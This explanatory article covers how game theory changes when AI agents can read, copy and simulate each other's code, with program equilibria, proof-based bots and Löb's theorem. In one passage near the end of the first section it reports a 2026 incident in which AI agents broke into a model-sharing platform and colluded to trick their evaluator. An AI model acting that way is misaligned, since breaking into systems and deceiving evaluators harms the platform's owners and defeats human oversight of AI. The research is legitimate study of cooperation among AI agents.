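# How strategic interaction among advanced AI systems differs from game theory for people and firms

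## What does game theory assume about people and firms, and how do AI agents differ?

Game theory is the mathematical study of situations in which the result of one party's choice depends on what other parties choose. Economists, political scientists and biologists use it to analyse auctions, price wars, arms races and contests between animals. Each party is called a player, and a player's plan for what to do is called a strategy. A payoff is a number representing how much a player values a possible outcome. Game theorists developed most of the theory with people, firms and states in mind.

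AI agents now face the same kind of situation. A language-model agent is a large language model set up to take actions toward a goal, such as buying supplies, negotiating a price or writing software, and it may be dealing with another such agent. In *An Economy of AI Agents*, Hadfield and Koh (2025) argue that economists cannot simply relabel the humans in their existing models as machines, partly because small differences in behaviour can grow large once many agents respond to one another, and partly because AI agents may have moves that people lack. An agent might read another's source code before acting, choose what to remember, or change its own preferences mid-game.

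How much such moves matter depends on what happens without them, and the usual test case is the Prisoner's Dilemma.

### The Prisoner's Dilemma

The game dates from about 1950, when the mathematician Albert Tucker told the story of two prisoners in a lecture at Stanford. The *Prisoner's Dilemma* entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that Tucker may have been presenting the work of a graduate student, John Nash. In the game's simplest form, two players, Alice and Bob, each choose once whether to cooperate or defect, without first seeing the other's choice. Alice's payoff comes first in each cell.

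| | Bob cooperates | Bob defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Alice cooperates** | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| **Alice defects** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

If Bob cooperates, Alice gets 3 by defecting and 2 by cooperating. If Bob defects, she gets 1 by defecting and 0 by cooperating. Defecting is better for her either way, so it is said to dominate cooperating. Bob faces the same payoffs, so two rational players both defect and get 1 each, although they would get 2 each if both cooperated. Moving from mutual defection to mutual cooperation would be a Pareto improvement, a change that makes at least one player better off and none worse off.

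Mutual defection is also the game's only Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies in which no player can gain by changing only their own. Mutual cooperation is not an equilibrium because either player gains 1 by switching to defection. Nor are the outcomes where only one player defects, because the cooperator would do better by defecting too.

Talking it over does not help. Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues (2020), in *Open Problems in Cooperative AI*, stress that both players already know everything relevant about the game, so the obstacle is commitment, since each would gain by breaking a promise to cooperate. If Alice bound herself to cooperate whatever Bob did, he would defect and get 3. She needs a conditional commitment, which is a binding promise that depends on what Bob does. If she can bind herself to cooperate exactly when Bob cooperates, he gets 2 by cooperating and 1 by defecting, so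 he cooperates.

### How people and firms get out of it

People do cooperate in situations like this, and game theorists usually explain it by repetition. Someone who cheats a neighbour today will meet the neighbour again tomorrow. Conitzer and Oesterheld (2023), in *Foundations of Cooperative AI*, illustrate this with a strategy called grim trigger, in which a player cooperates until someone defects and then defects forever.

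Let γ be the weight, between 0 and 1, that players give the next round relative to the current one. Against grim trigger, a player who keeps cooperating gets 2 in every round, worth 2/(1 − γ) in total. A player who defects gets 3 at once and 1 in every later round, worth 3 + γ/(1 − γ). Cooperating is at least as good whenever γ is 1/2 or more, so the threat of retaliation alone can then sustain cooperation between two players.

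The argument holds only if the players do not both know which round is the last. If they do, defection dominates in that round, so nothing that happens there can deter defection in the round before, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. Real people do not follow this reasoning closely. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the decision theorist Howard Raiffa ran informal experiments around 1951 in which neither coached nor uncoached subjects behaved as it implies.

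Grim trigger is one case of a wider result called the folk theorem, so named because it circulated among game theorists in the 1950s before anyone published it. The theorem says that if players are patient enough, a repeated game has an equilibrium for almost any division of payoffs the game makes possible, provided each player gets more than the minimum the others could force on that player. In the Prisoner's Dilemma that minimum is 1, because a player who always defects gets at least that. If Alice and Bob both cooperate in six rounds out of ten, and Alice defects while Bob cooperates in the other four, Alice averages 2.4 and Bob 1.2. Patient players can sustain this arrangement in equilibrium even though it favors Alice, because refusing his part would leave Bob with 1.

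Having so many equilibria creates a problem called equilibrium selection, because the theorem does not determine which one the players will reach. Conitzer and Oesterheld add that some games, such as nuclear war, happen only once, and that cooperation through repetition can be brittle. In a model by Moon and Conitzer, news of a defection travels through a social network and other members punish the defector. As the researchers gradually changed the model's parameters, the largest group able to sustain cooperation fell abruptly from everyone to no one.

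Reputation extends the effect of repeated play to strangers. Bob may never meet Alice again, but he has something to lose if his next trading partner will hear how he treated her. Dafoe and colleagues compare a good reputation to collateral that its owner puts up in each passing encounter. Contracts and courts instead change the payoffs. If a court reliably fines anyone who defects, and the fine exceeds 1, then defecting pays less than 2 against a cooperator and less than 0 against a defector. Cooperation then dominates, even if Alice and Bob play only once.

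Both remedies require a way to consistently identify who did what. Hadfield and Koh trace how much work went into making this possible. The Qin state in China imposed surnames to tax people, Athens reserved access to its courts for registered citizens, and firms today must register with a state before they can sue or be sued there.

### What the standard account takes for granted

Behind all this lie four assumptions so natural for human beings that textbooks seldom dwell on them.

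Alice cannot read Bob's mind, so she has to rely on his past conduct and his word. The remedies above exist largely to make up for this. But two computer programs can each take the other's full code as input. *Math for AI safety* (2026), an introduction to the field for mathematicians, describes this as a degree of transparency that humans cannot reach.

Alice and Bob also decide separately. *Non-Cooperative Games* (Nash, 1951) bases its theory on the assumption that each participant acts independently, without collaborating or communicating with the others. People usually also assume, without noticing, a stronger form of independence, that Alice's choice gives her no information about Bob's. This is often false for software. Conitzer and Oesterheld observe that programs are routinely copied, and that different people may well send copies or near-copies of one agent to act for them. Philosophers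 disagree about whether a player should cooperate with its own copy.

Each player also has one body and one history. Nobody can copy Bob, or wipe his memory and try again, and the person Alice punishes in round five is the same one who cheated her in round four. By contrast, AI developers may spread the cost of training one system over millions of instances, which *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) treats as basic to the subject. An owner can also delete an agent and start a new one, which weakens any remedy that relies on the agent's past. But control over memory can be useful, because an AI system could credibly commit to erasing a secret, whereas a person or company cannot reliably forget one.

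Finally, people have limited power to bind themselves. A general can make an unconditional commitment by burning the boats to rule out retreat. Dafoe and colleagues note that a conditional commitment is much harder for one party to make alone, probably because it ties that party to a more complicated pattern of behaviour. They add that most conditional commitments in society may need several parties to consent, as a contract does. Software can carry out complicated conditions exactly as written. Hammond and colleagues think this could let AI agents make promises where contracts would have gaps, but could also make extortion more effective.

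| | People | Firms | AI agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Reasoning** | Hidden; others infer it from conduct | Partly open, through bylaws and published policies | Readable in principle as code and weights, though hard to interpret |
| **Trial runs** | Impossible | Impossible | Possible for anyone who can run a copy |
| **Duplicates** | None | Branches may share rules, but not staff | Exact copies and near-copies are routine |
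| **History** | One life, one memory | One legal record, which owners can shed at some cost | Owners can copy, erase or restart it |
| **Self-binding** | Mostly through law and reputation | Law and reputation, plus charters | Also through code, if others can verify which code is running |

A sceptic of this distinction can point to the middle column, since outsiders have always been able to see some of how firms and states work. *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs* (Critch, Dennis and Russell, 2022) opens with a company that reads another company's bylaws much as one program might read another's source code, and its mathematics is meant for institutions as well as machines. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) likewise counts company bylaws and government constitutions, alongside software and model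 weights, as ways for a player to make a commitment that others can inspect.

Real AI agents also fall short of the ideal because they have limited access to each other's models. In most practical settings, Duclaux and colleagues point out, one party can only query the other's model without seeing its weights, or knows little more than that both agents come from the same model family. Even full access would leave some uncertainty, because today's agents run on models with hundreds of billions of numerical parameters or more, and researchers still poorly understand how those parameters produce behaviour.

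The sceptic is largely right that AI agents differ from people and firms only in degree in their openness and self-binding, although the degree can be large. Bylaws constrain a chief executive but don't reveal the executive's judgement, while a program's code determines what the program does with a given input. The ability to copy and rerun an agent is a difference in kind. A state can stage a war game with its own officers playing the enemy, but it cannot run the enemy's actual cabinet a thousand times and count how often it backs down. Someone with a copy of an AI agent can routinely run the equivalent test.

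### Who is the player?

An AI agent usually acts on behalf of a person or organisation, called its principal, so "AI player" could refer to either the agent or the principal. If Alice and Bob each send an agent to play the Prisoner's Dilemma, there are two games. Alice and Bob first choose which agents to send, and the agents then choose whether to cooperate or defect. Critch and colleagues treat the principals' choice as a higher-level game with its own strategies and equilibria.

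The best choice for an agent can differ from the best choice for its principal. For an agent that must pick an action once, defection dominates. But Alice may do better by sending an agent that doesn't always defect, because Bob's agent may respond to the kind of agent she sends. When agents can read each other's programs, the principals' game has equilibria, called program equilibria, in which both agents cooperate. Conitzer and Oesterheld find this outside view convenient because ordinary game theory applies to the principals unchanged. However, it requires the designers to be rational, and it doesn't settle how the agent itself should reason or learn when it meets a copy of itself or suspects that someone is simulating it.

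The economist Thomas Schelling argued in 1960 that a negotiator can gain by having someone with different incentives bargain for them, and later work often finds that the ideal delegate is less desperate for a deal than the principal. A principal can only partly shape a human delegate's preferences, but Hadfield and Koh observe that a principal can in theory choose an AI agent's preferences quite freely, and they warn of a race to the bottom. If Alice and Bob are dividing 100 dollars and each deploys an agent that refuses anything below 60, neither gets anything, even though each choice is a sensible way to press for a larger share.

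The choice of agent can also support cooperation by revealing something about the principal. *Moral AI and the Erosion of Its Own Demand* (2026) presents a model in which some people would like to cooperate but cannot see one another's intentions. They may use an AI agent that forces its user to cooperate, and others can see which agent they chose. Seeing this restriction can substitute for knowing a person's intentions, which makes cooperation possible even when hidden goodwill alone would not be enough.

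All of this assumes that the agent pursues what its principal wants. Developers cannot yet guarantee that, and Hadfield and Koh compare the problem to an employment contract that doesn't cover every situation. Even if every agent did pursue what its principal wanted, the agents would still interact strategically with each other.

### Nearly aligned agents, terrible outcome

Conitzer and Oesterheld make that last point with the Traveler's Dilemma, which the economist Kaushik Basu introduced in 1994 as a parable about two travellers claiming money from an airline. In their version, two AI agents jointly provide a service. Each chooses a quality level from 0 to 7, and the service's overall quality is the lower of the two numbers. Humanity cares about overall quality but is not a player. Each agent's payoff is overall quality plus a bonus of 4 if it chose the lower number, 2 if the two tied,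 and 0 if it chose the higher.

If both agents choose a quality of 7, each gets 9, but an agent that drops to 6 gets 6 + 4 = 10. If both choose 6, each gets 8, and an agent that drops to 5 gets 9. Dropping one level gains a point all the way down to 1, where a tie pays 3 and a drop to 0 pays 4. At 0, neither agent can go lower, and one that raises its quality alone gets nothing, so the game's only equilibrium is for both to choose 0. Each agent then gets 2, and the service is worthless.

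Lengthening the quality scale beyond 7 while keeping the bonus at 4 brings the agents as close to perfect alignment as one likes. An agent that drops one level from a tie loses 1 in quality and gains half the bonus, so it benefits from dropping whenever the bonus is above 2. With quality levels from 0 to 8,000, a bonus of 4 is only a twentieth of one per cent of the range, yet the only equilibrium is still 0. Conitzer and Oesterheld add that the same numbers could describe two agents that are each perfectly aligned with a different group of people, where the groups' aims conflict slightly.

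People often escape this trap. *Virtual Observability in Sequential Play* (2025) reviews laboratory experiments on the Traveler's Dilemma, from around 2000 onward, in which behaviour did not match the equilibrium. It would be risky to count on AI agents being equally bad at game theory. Conitzer and Oesterheld expect typical learning algorithms based only on their own payoff to converge on 0.

However, language-model agents do not always act like such learners. Duclaux and colleagues cite reports on the July 2026 incidents in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. While cooperating to trick the evaluator, some agents ended their own runs to obtain information for others, which looks irrational for a player concerned only with its own result.

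## What becomes possible when agents can read each other's code?

Two players who meet only once, with no court above them, can't rely on repetition, reputation or legal enforcement. But if they are programs, or send programs to act for them, each side can read the other's code before acting. Conitzer and Oesterheld illustrate this with two charitable funds, each with a final 10,000 dollars to give away. Both value a dollar spent on global warming at 2 units, whichever fund spends it. Each values a dollar spent on cleaning its own town's streets at 3 units, and gets nothing from cleaning the other town's streets.

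If both funds fight global warming, each counts 40,000 units. If both clean their own streets, each counts 30,000. If one cleans its streets while the other fights global warming, the first counts 50,000 and the second counts 20,000. Subtracting 20,000 from each figure and dividing by 10,000 gives the Prisoner's Dilemma payoffs of 2, 1, 3 and 0. Now suppose each fund hands the decision to a program and publishes the program's code, perhaps because donors demand it.

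### Program games

A program game can be built on any two-player game. Instead of choosing actions, the players submit programs, and each program receives the other's source code as input and outputs an action. If Alice submits program p and Bob submits program q, Alice plays p(q) and Bob plays q(p). Their payoffs are u₁(p(q), q(p)) and u₂(p(q), q(p)), where u₁ and u₂ are Alice's and Bob's payoff functions in the original game.

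A program equilibrium is a Nash equilibrium of this new game, a pair of programs where neither player could gain by submitting a different one. Programs that run forever would leave the outcome undefined, so theorists either exclude them or treat them as playing a default action, such as defecting.

In the ordinary Prisoner's Dilemma, Bob's action stays the same when Alice switches hers, but in the program game, Bob's program may respond to the switch. Two programs that always defect are still in equilibrium, though, because players may submit programs that ignore their input. More generally, Duclaux and colleagues prove that any equilibrium of the original game in which players don't randomise is also a program equilibrium.

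Several people arrived at the idea separately. Preston McAfee in 1984 and J. V. Howard in 1988 each described a program that cooperates with itself and that no opponent can exploit. Around the same time, the economist Ken Binmore considered players who exchange complete descriptions of themselves before a game, but he still regarded cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma as irrational. Ariel Rubinstein returned to the subject in a 1998 book. Tennenholtz named the idea in *Program Equilibrium* (2004), building on an observation he traces to John von Neumann, that a program is both a set of instructions and a file that another program can read and compare.

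### Cooperating only with an identical program

The four authors who found cooperation all used the same program, which cooperates if the other program's text is identical to its own and otherwise defects. Researchers now often call it CliqueBot. Standard programming techniques let code reproduce its own text, so the comparison is easy.

If Alice and Bob both submit CliqueBot, both programs cooperate and each player gets 2. If Bob submits anything else, Alice's program defects, and the most Bob can get is 1. The same holds for Alice, so the pair is a program equilibrium, and the players can cooperate without repeated play, reputation or enforcement by a court.

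Tennenholtz extended the method to other games and proved a folk theorem like the one for repeated play. Under this theorem, as stated in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024), a set of payoffs can arise in a program equilibrium exactly when two conditions hold. The players must be able to produce those payoffs in the original game by randomising independently, and each player must get at least the lowest payoff the others could force on them.

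For example, suppose Alice's program cooperates with probability 0.6 and Bob's always cooperates, but each defects if the other's code differs from the agreed text. Alice then averages 2.4 and Bob 1.2, an unequal split that patient players can also sustain in a repeated game. If Bob submitted any other program, Alice's would defect and he would get at most 1, so he has no reason to deviate even when the game is played only once.

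The equilibrium depends on both players submitting exactly the same text. If Bob's programmer adds a comment to CliqueBot or renames a variable, the two programs defect on each other, even though they would behave identically against everyone else. The charitable funds would have this problem immediately, since each fund's software probably contains code about its own causes. A designer could add a list of approved programs, but someone would have to decide in advance which ones to include. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) compares a world of such programs to a war between incompatible cliques.

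Ideally, a program would respond to what the other program does rather than to how its author wrote it. If both programs try to do this by running the other and copying its action, Alice's program runs Bob's, which runs Alice's, and neither ever finishes. Van der Hoek, Witteveen and Wooldridge (2011), in *Program equilibrium*, instead looked for pairs of actions that are consistent with both programs' conditions. Barasz and colleagues object that many interesting cases have several such pairs, or none. For example, if each program cooperates exactly when the other does, mutual cooperation and mutual defection are both consistent.

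### Cooperating on proof

Barasz and colleagues describe a program they call FairBot, which analyzes its opponent's code instead of running it. FairBot searches for a proof that the opponent will cooperate with it, cooperates if there is one, and defects if there isn't. They credit the idea to unpublished work by Vladimir Slepnev. Duclaux and colleagues call their version DupocBot, for "defect unless proof of cooperation".

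The proofs are in a formal system such as Peano arithmetic, a standard set of axioms for the whole numbers. Mathematicians can encode programs and proofs as numbers, so such a system can also express facts about what a program does and what the system itself can prove.

DupocBot cooperates only if it finds a proof that its opponent cooperates, so no opponent can exploit it as long as the formal system is sound, meaning that it proves only true statements. The outcome is harder to see when DupocBot meets a copy of itself. Each copy cooperates only if it can prove that the other does, which seems to require proving that the other has a proof, and so on without end. Critch and colleagues asked about 100 computer science graduate students and faculty, across several talks, what would happen. After five minutes of discussion in small groups, around 95 per cent guessed that the search for a proof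 would fail and the program would defect.

Both copies cooperate because of a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955. Suppose a formal system can prove that if a certain statement is provable in the system, then the statement is true. By Löb's theorem, the system can then prove the statement itself. A mathematician who trusts the system believes that everything it proves is true, but the system can confirm this about a particular statement only when it can already prove that statement. The logician Raymond Smullyan illustrated the theorem with a cure that works only if the patient believes in it, and argued that such a cure is bound to work.

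Let A be the statement that Alice's copy of DupocBot cooperates with Bob's, and let B be the statement that Bob's copy cooperates with Alice's.

1. If A has a proof, Bob's copy finds it and cooperates, so B is true. If B has a proof, Alice's copy finds it and cooperates, so A is true.
2. Any proof of the combined statement "A and B" also supplies a proof of each half.
3. So if "A and B" has a proof, then A and B are both true.
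4. Reaching step 3 took nothing but the code of the two programs and some elementary logic, so the formal system can prove step 3 too.
5. By Löb's theorem, the system can therefore prove "A and B". Both searches succeed, and both programs cooperate.

The programs avoid an endless regress because the proof of Löb's theorem uses a sentence that refers to itself. Critch and colleagues describe it roughly as "if this sentence is verified, the agents will cooperate". Suppose the programs could verify that sentence. They could also verify that they had done so, and from these two facts they could verify that they will cooperate, which makes them cooperate. So if the sentence is verified, the programs cooperate. This is what the sentence asserts, so the reasoning verifies the sentence, and the programs cooperate.

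Two DupocBots cooperate with each other, although mutual defection may seem equally consistent, since both programs would defect if both searches failed. Barasz and colleagues explain that the code determines the outcome, because DupocBot needs a proof to cooperate but not to defect.

Two copies of DupocBot also form an equilibrium. Bob could get more than 2 only if his program defected while Alice's cooperated, and the soundness of the proof system rules that out. Unlike CliqueBot, DupocBot cooperates with versions of itself written in other programming languages, and even with versions that search for proofs in certain other formal systems.

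It also cooperates with a program that always cooperates, scoring 2 when it could have scored 3 by defecting. Barasz and colleagues regard this as a mistake. They point out that someone with a cold could describe the virus as "cooperating" by not mutating into something worse, but nobody would repay it by infecting their friends. Their alternative, PrudentBot, cooperates only if it can prove both that the opponent cooperates with it and that the opponent defects against a program that always defects. A program that always cooperates fails the second test, so PrudentBot defects against it. DupocBot and PrudentBot itself pass both tests.

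### Limited searches and surprising matches

DupocBot as described so far can't be implemented, because no algorithm can determine in every case whether a statement has a proof. A real version has to limit its search, so DupocBot(k) checks every proof up to k characters long and defects if none of them shows that its opponent will cooperate.

In 2019 Critch proved a version of Löb's theorem for proof searches of limited length. Let p(k) be a statement that depends on k, such as "DupocBot(k) cooperates with its copy". Suppose the formal system can prove, for every large enough k, that if p(k) has a proof of at most k characters, then p(k) is true. Then p(k) does have a proof of at most k characters for every k above some threshold. So when k is large enough, two copies of DupocBot(k) find the proof and cooperate.

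The limit on proof length matters when it is low. A program that searches only proofs of up to 10 characters can't prove anything about any opponent, even one that always defects. With a limit of a billion characters, about 200,000 pages by Critch and colleagues' count, the program can easily prove that such an opponent defects.

Critch and colleagues point out that the theorem holds regardless of the order in which the programs search for a proof. Checking every possible text in alphabetical order takes time that grows exponentially with the length of the proof, but programs that check the known proof of mutual cooperation first finish in a fraction of a second. Checking the known proof first helps most when the designers expect to meet each other's programs, and less when the opponent is unfamiliar. The result also extends to probabilistic cooperation. In a variant, each program looks for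 a proof that the other cooperates with probability at least q, and then cooperates with probability q. If q is at least one half, both cooperate with probability at least 2q − 1, which is 90 per cent when q is 0.95.

Searching for proofs can also produce mutual defection between programs that look friendly. CupodBot, short for "cooperate unless proof of defection", is DupocBot with the actions swapped. It defects only if it can prove that its opponent will defect, so it never takes advantage of a cooperator. Yet two copies of CupodBot defect on each other, for the same reason that two copies of DupocBot cooperate. A proof that both defect would make both defect, so by Löb's theorem such a proof exists, and both copies find it.

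Critch and colleagues warn that two organisations may be cooperating only because neither understands the other well enough to predict a betrayal. If each is ready to defect once it can predict that the other will, more openness could lead both to predict defection and then defect. Critch and colleagues suggest that such organisations adopt a policy of cooperating once they can confirm that the other side will, and do so before opening themselves to inspection. This is only an analogy, since organisations differ in many ways from the proof-searching programs that the theorems cover.

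Even small changes to the condition for cooperating can have unexpected effects. The program CIMCIC cooperates if it can prove that its own cooperation would imply the opponent's. Two copies of CIMCIC cooperate, although they might seem likely to get stuck waiting for each other. CIMCIC and DupocBot also cooperate with each other.

The program DIMCID defects if it can prove that its own cooperation would imply the opponent's defection. As an easy exercise, Critch and colleagues asked what DIMCID does against a program that always cooperates, and they answered that it cooperates. Duclaux and colleagues show that this answer is wrong and that DIMCID defects against every program when its search limit is large enough. In logic, "if I cooperate, you defect" counts as true whenever I don't cooperate. A proof that DIMCID defects would therefore also prove the condition that makes it defect, and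 by Löb's theorem such a proof exists, whatever the opponent does. Designers can hardly rely on intuition to predict what their programs will do, since even specialists got this exercise wrong.

### DupocBot against CupodBot

In 2022, Critch and colleagues could not determine what happens when DupocBot meets CupodBot. They conjectured that DupocBot defects and CupodBot cooperates, and they saw how symmetry might prove it. Since the programs are mirror images, they should take opposite actions. DupocBot never cooperates with a defector, so it must be the one that defects. But swapping "cooperate" and "defect" in the two programs does not swap them inside the system that checks the proofs. A statement and its mirror image might then have proofs of different lengths, so one program's search could find a proof while the other's reached its limit.

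Duclaux and colleagues settled the question in November 2026 by choosing a formal system in which the swap works. They add two symbols to Peano arithmetic, one for each action, and an axiom that one symbol stands for 0 and the other for 1, without specifying which. Exchanging the two symbols throughout a valid proof gives another valid proof of the same length. The researchers also had to name programs so that exchanging the symbols in a program's name gives the name of its mirror image.

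DupocBot searches for a proof that CupodBot cooperates, while CupodBot searches for a proof that DupocBot defects. The two statements are symmetric, so either both searches succeed or both fail. If both succeeded, CupodBot would defect even though DupocBot had proved that CupodBot would cooperate, which is impossible in a sound system. Both searches therefore fail, and each program uses its default, so DupocBot defects and CupodBot cooperates. This result holds for every search limit k, but only in the formal system that Duclaux and colleagues chose.

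In payoffs, with the row program's first, the matches come out as follows when k is large.

| | Always cooperates | Always defects | DupocBot | CupodBot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **DupocBot** | 2, 2 | 1, 1 | 2, 2 | 3, 0 |
| **CupodBot** | 2, 2 | 1, 1 | 0, 3 | 1, 1 |

Against these four opponents, DupocBot never does worse than CupodBot, and it does better against both of the programs that search for proofs.

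Duclaux and colleagues also wrote the whole framework in Lean, a language in which a small, trusted program called the kernel checks every step of a proof. The code has about 159,000 lines and 11,000 theorems and lemmas. The researchers designed the definitions and the main statements, and AI agents built on Anthropic's Claude models wrote most of the rest in about two months. The kernel rejects faulty proofs, so readers don't have to trust the agents, but they still have to check that the definitions describe the intended games. The researchers reduced that task to checking ten definitions.

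The outcomes of some matches are still unknown because of a hard problem in logic. If one program cooperates because its search failed, its opponent has to prove that the search fails in order to predict this. Such a proof may be longer than the opponent's limit allows, and nobody knows in general how long these proofs must be.

PrudentBot faces the same difficulty because it must prove that its opponent, when facing a program that always defects, would fail to find a proof that the program cooperates. Barasz and colleagues avoided this by giving PrudentBot unlimited searches and a stronger formal system for that test. Duclaux and colleagues show that a version with limited searches exists, but whether it cooperates with a copy of itself depends on the unsolved problem. The two copies cooperate if the necessary proofs fit within the limit and defect otherwise.

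### Running the other program

Proofs about an opponent also require code that someone can reason about. Cooper and colleagues point out that it may be difficult or impossible to prove anything about the output of a large neural network. Running the network is much easier, as long as there is a way to stop the programs from running each other in an endless loop.

*Robust program equilibrium* (Oesterheld, 2019) describes a simple program called the ε-grounded FairBot. With some small probability ε, it cooperates. Otherwise it runs the opponent's program against its own and copies the action the opponent's program takes.

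When two copies meet, each program, real or simulated, simulates the other with probability 1 − ε and otherwise cooperates outright. The chance that the chain goes at least n simulations deep is (1 − ε)ⁿ, which shrinks toward zero as n grows, so the chain ends with probability 1. Its expected length is (1 − ε)/ε, or 99 simulations if ε is 1 per cent. The last program in the chain cooperates, and each earlier program copies the action of the one it simulated, so both real programs cooperate.

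Now suppose Bob replaces his copy with a program that always defects. Alice's program cooperates with probability ε, giving Bob 3, and otherwise copies his defection, giving him 1. Bob's expected payoff is

3ε + 1(1 − ε) = 1 + 2ε.

Bob would have got 2 by keeping the original program, so defecting gives him less whenever ε is below 1/2. Defecting only some of the time doesn't help either. If Bob's program defects with probability d, Alice's program cooperates with probability 1 − (1 − ε)d, and Bob's payoff is 2 − d(1 − 2ε). When ε is below 1/2, this is less than 2 for any d above 0.

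The limit depends on the payoffs. *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (Oesterheld, 2022) gives it as 2/3, because in that paper's version of the game mutual cooperation yields 3 and defecting on a cooperator yields 4. A designer who wants fewer simulations can choose a larger ε. At ε = 0.4, a constant defector gets 1.8, still less than 2, and the expected chain is 1.5 simulations long.

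Oesterheld compares the program to tit for tat, the strategy for repeated games that starts by cooperating and then copies the opponent's last move. The program copies the opponent's move in a simulation, so the two programs in effect play a repeated game in simulation before making one real move. The chain of simulations continues with probability 1 − ε, which plays the same role as the weight γ on the next round of a repeated game. Both must be at least 1/2, γ for grim trigger and 1 − ε for the ε-grounded program.

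Against a program that always defects, this program's average payoff is only 1 − ε, so it is slightly exploitable, whereas DupocBot is not. Like DupocBot, it also does not exploit a program that always cooperates. However, it works without analyzing the opponent's code, and it treats any two programs that behave alike in the same way.

Oesterheld's 2022 paper shows that programs built on different remedies for CliqueBot's fragility can cooperate with one another. The ε-grounded program, DupocBot and CIMCIC all do so, as does PrudentBot with a small adjustment to allow for the ε chance of cooperation. Only CliqueBot does not cooperate with the others. When DupocBot meets the ε-grounded program, for example, a proof that the ε-grounded program cooperates would make DupocBot cooperate. The ε-grounded program would then cooperate too, since it either cooperates outright or copies DupocBot. By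 Löb's theorem, this conditional again implies that such a proof exists, so both programs cooperate.

### Three or more players

The natural extension to three players is to simulate both opponents, but each simulation can then start two more. Cooper and colleagues calculate that for ε below 1/2, the process finishes with probability at most ε/(1 − ε). At ε = 1 per cent, it would run forever about 99 times out of 100.

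In some games, a program can sustain cooperation by simulating one opponent chosen at random. In a three-player Prisoner's Dilemma, it can copy that opponent's move, because defecting hurts all the other players and nobody has to identify the culprit. But in other games, punishment has to fall on the right player, and simulating Bob and finding that he defects doesn't show whether he started it or was punishing Carol.

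Cooper and colleagues solve this by giving the programs a shared sequence of random numbers. Each program counts how many numbers come up before the first one below ε, and uses the count as the number of earlier rounds in an imaginary repeated game. It then simulates every program, including itself, in those earlier rounds by passing on the sequence with numbers removed from the start. Each simulated program has fewer earlier rounds to simulate than the program running it, so the process finishes. Each program also has access to the whole imaginary history, so it can identify who defected first. This method can support any feasible payoffs that give each player strictly more than the minimum the others could force. However, the expected running time can be infinite unless the programs store and reuse their results.

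Cooper and colleagues use an example of three pirates with 30 gold pieces to show that simulation is limited without shared random numbers. If all three cooperate, each gets 10. If only one defects, that pirate gets 14 and the others get nothing. Two pirates can prevent this by both hiring lawyers, which leaves everyone with 9, but a single lawyer has no effect against a defector.

Suppose the first pirate's program defects with probability 3/4. It can coordinate its random choices so that, within any one program's simulations, it defects in every simulated round or in none. Each of the other two programs then detects the defection with probability 3/4, independently of the other, so both hire lawyers only 9/16 of the time. The first pirate gets 9 in those cases and an average of 13 in the rest, for an overall average of 10.75, which beats the 10 from cooperating. Punishing by defecting instead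 of hiring lawyers works no better.

Cooper and colleagues prove that no program relying only on simulation can fix this if the programs can't punish one another by running forever. Tennenholtz's programs can support cooperation here because they compare texts, so every player is certain to notice a deviation. In games where each player's payoff is a sum of separate effects from each player's action, simulation without shared randomness can support all the payoffs in the folk theorem except borderline ones. The Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs of 2, 1, 3 and 0 is such a game, because cooperating always lowers a player's own payoff by 1 and raises the other's by 2.

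### Too many equilibria, and nobody to choose

Reading each other's code gives players more equilibria but does not determine which one they will reach. Alice may submit a program that accepts only 2.4 for her and 1.2 for Bob, while Bob submits the reverse, and both then get 1. Barasz and colleagues acknowledge that in more complicated games, programs like theirs leave players with a bargaining problem that the theory does not resolve. They find it even harder to imagine three agents using only each other's code to agree on how to divide a prize that they lose unless a majority agrees.

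There is also no best program to submit, because for any program, somebody could write an opponent that defects against it and cooperates with all others. Barasz and colleagues think designers are unlikely to meet such a contrived opponent, but they could not turn that judgement into a useful definition of the best program.

Duclaux and colleagues studied the equilibria that arise when players can choose from only eight programs, including DupocBot, CupodBot and the two constant programs. They used slightly different payoffs, with 0 for mutual defection and −1 for a lone cooperator. They found three groups of equilibria. Both players always cooperate in the first group, both always defect in the second, and they both cooperate with probability 11/18 in the third. DupocBot is the only program that appears in every fully cooperative equilibrium.

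They then simulated populations in which the more successful programs become more common. Every population they tried reached full cooperation, and when they added two more programs to the library, 97.5 per cent did. This is encouraging for equilibrium selection, but it depends on the library being small and on every program seeing its opponent's full code.

Barasz and colleagues say their results do not yet mean that intelligent, rational agents will cooperate in a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma, chiefly because a perfectly reliable exchange of source code is so artificial. Critch and colleagues respond to this kind of doubt by arguing that players can reach a Nash equilibrium in a single round only if each somehow knows what the other will do. Players who understand each other that well could often use the same openness to reveal conditional commitments, and do better than they would in the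 ordinary equilibrium.

But designers still have to choose the programs, and to choose well they need to know how those programs will act when they meet. Critch and colleagues doubt that it makes sense to say designers are in equilibrium when they cannot predict the outcome of a single match. Of the audiences they asked, 95 per cent guessed that two copies of DupocBot would defect against each other, and a designer who made the same guess would see no reason to submit it.

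## Does code reading work with real AI systems and partial information?

DupocBot and similar bots are short programs whose code fully determines what they do. A language-model agent's behavior depends on the numerical weights of its neural network, the instructions its principal gives it, the tools it can use and whatever it reads while working.

Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving*, give two reasons why one network cannot usefully take another's weights as input. First, the reading network would need an input for each of the other's weights, so if each had to read the other, both would have to keep growing. Second, weights describe behaviour poorly. Renumbering a network's internal units rearranges its weights without changing what it does, and two training runs from different random starting points can produce networks that act alike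 but have very different weights. An agent that compared weights the way CliqueBot compares text would treat such networks as different.

Even a perfect understanding of a model's weights would not be enough to predict how it will act, because the same weights can run for Alice with instructions to bargain hard and for Bob with instructions to be generous.

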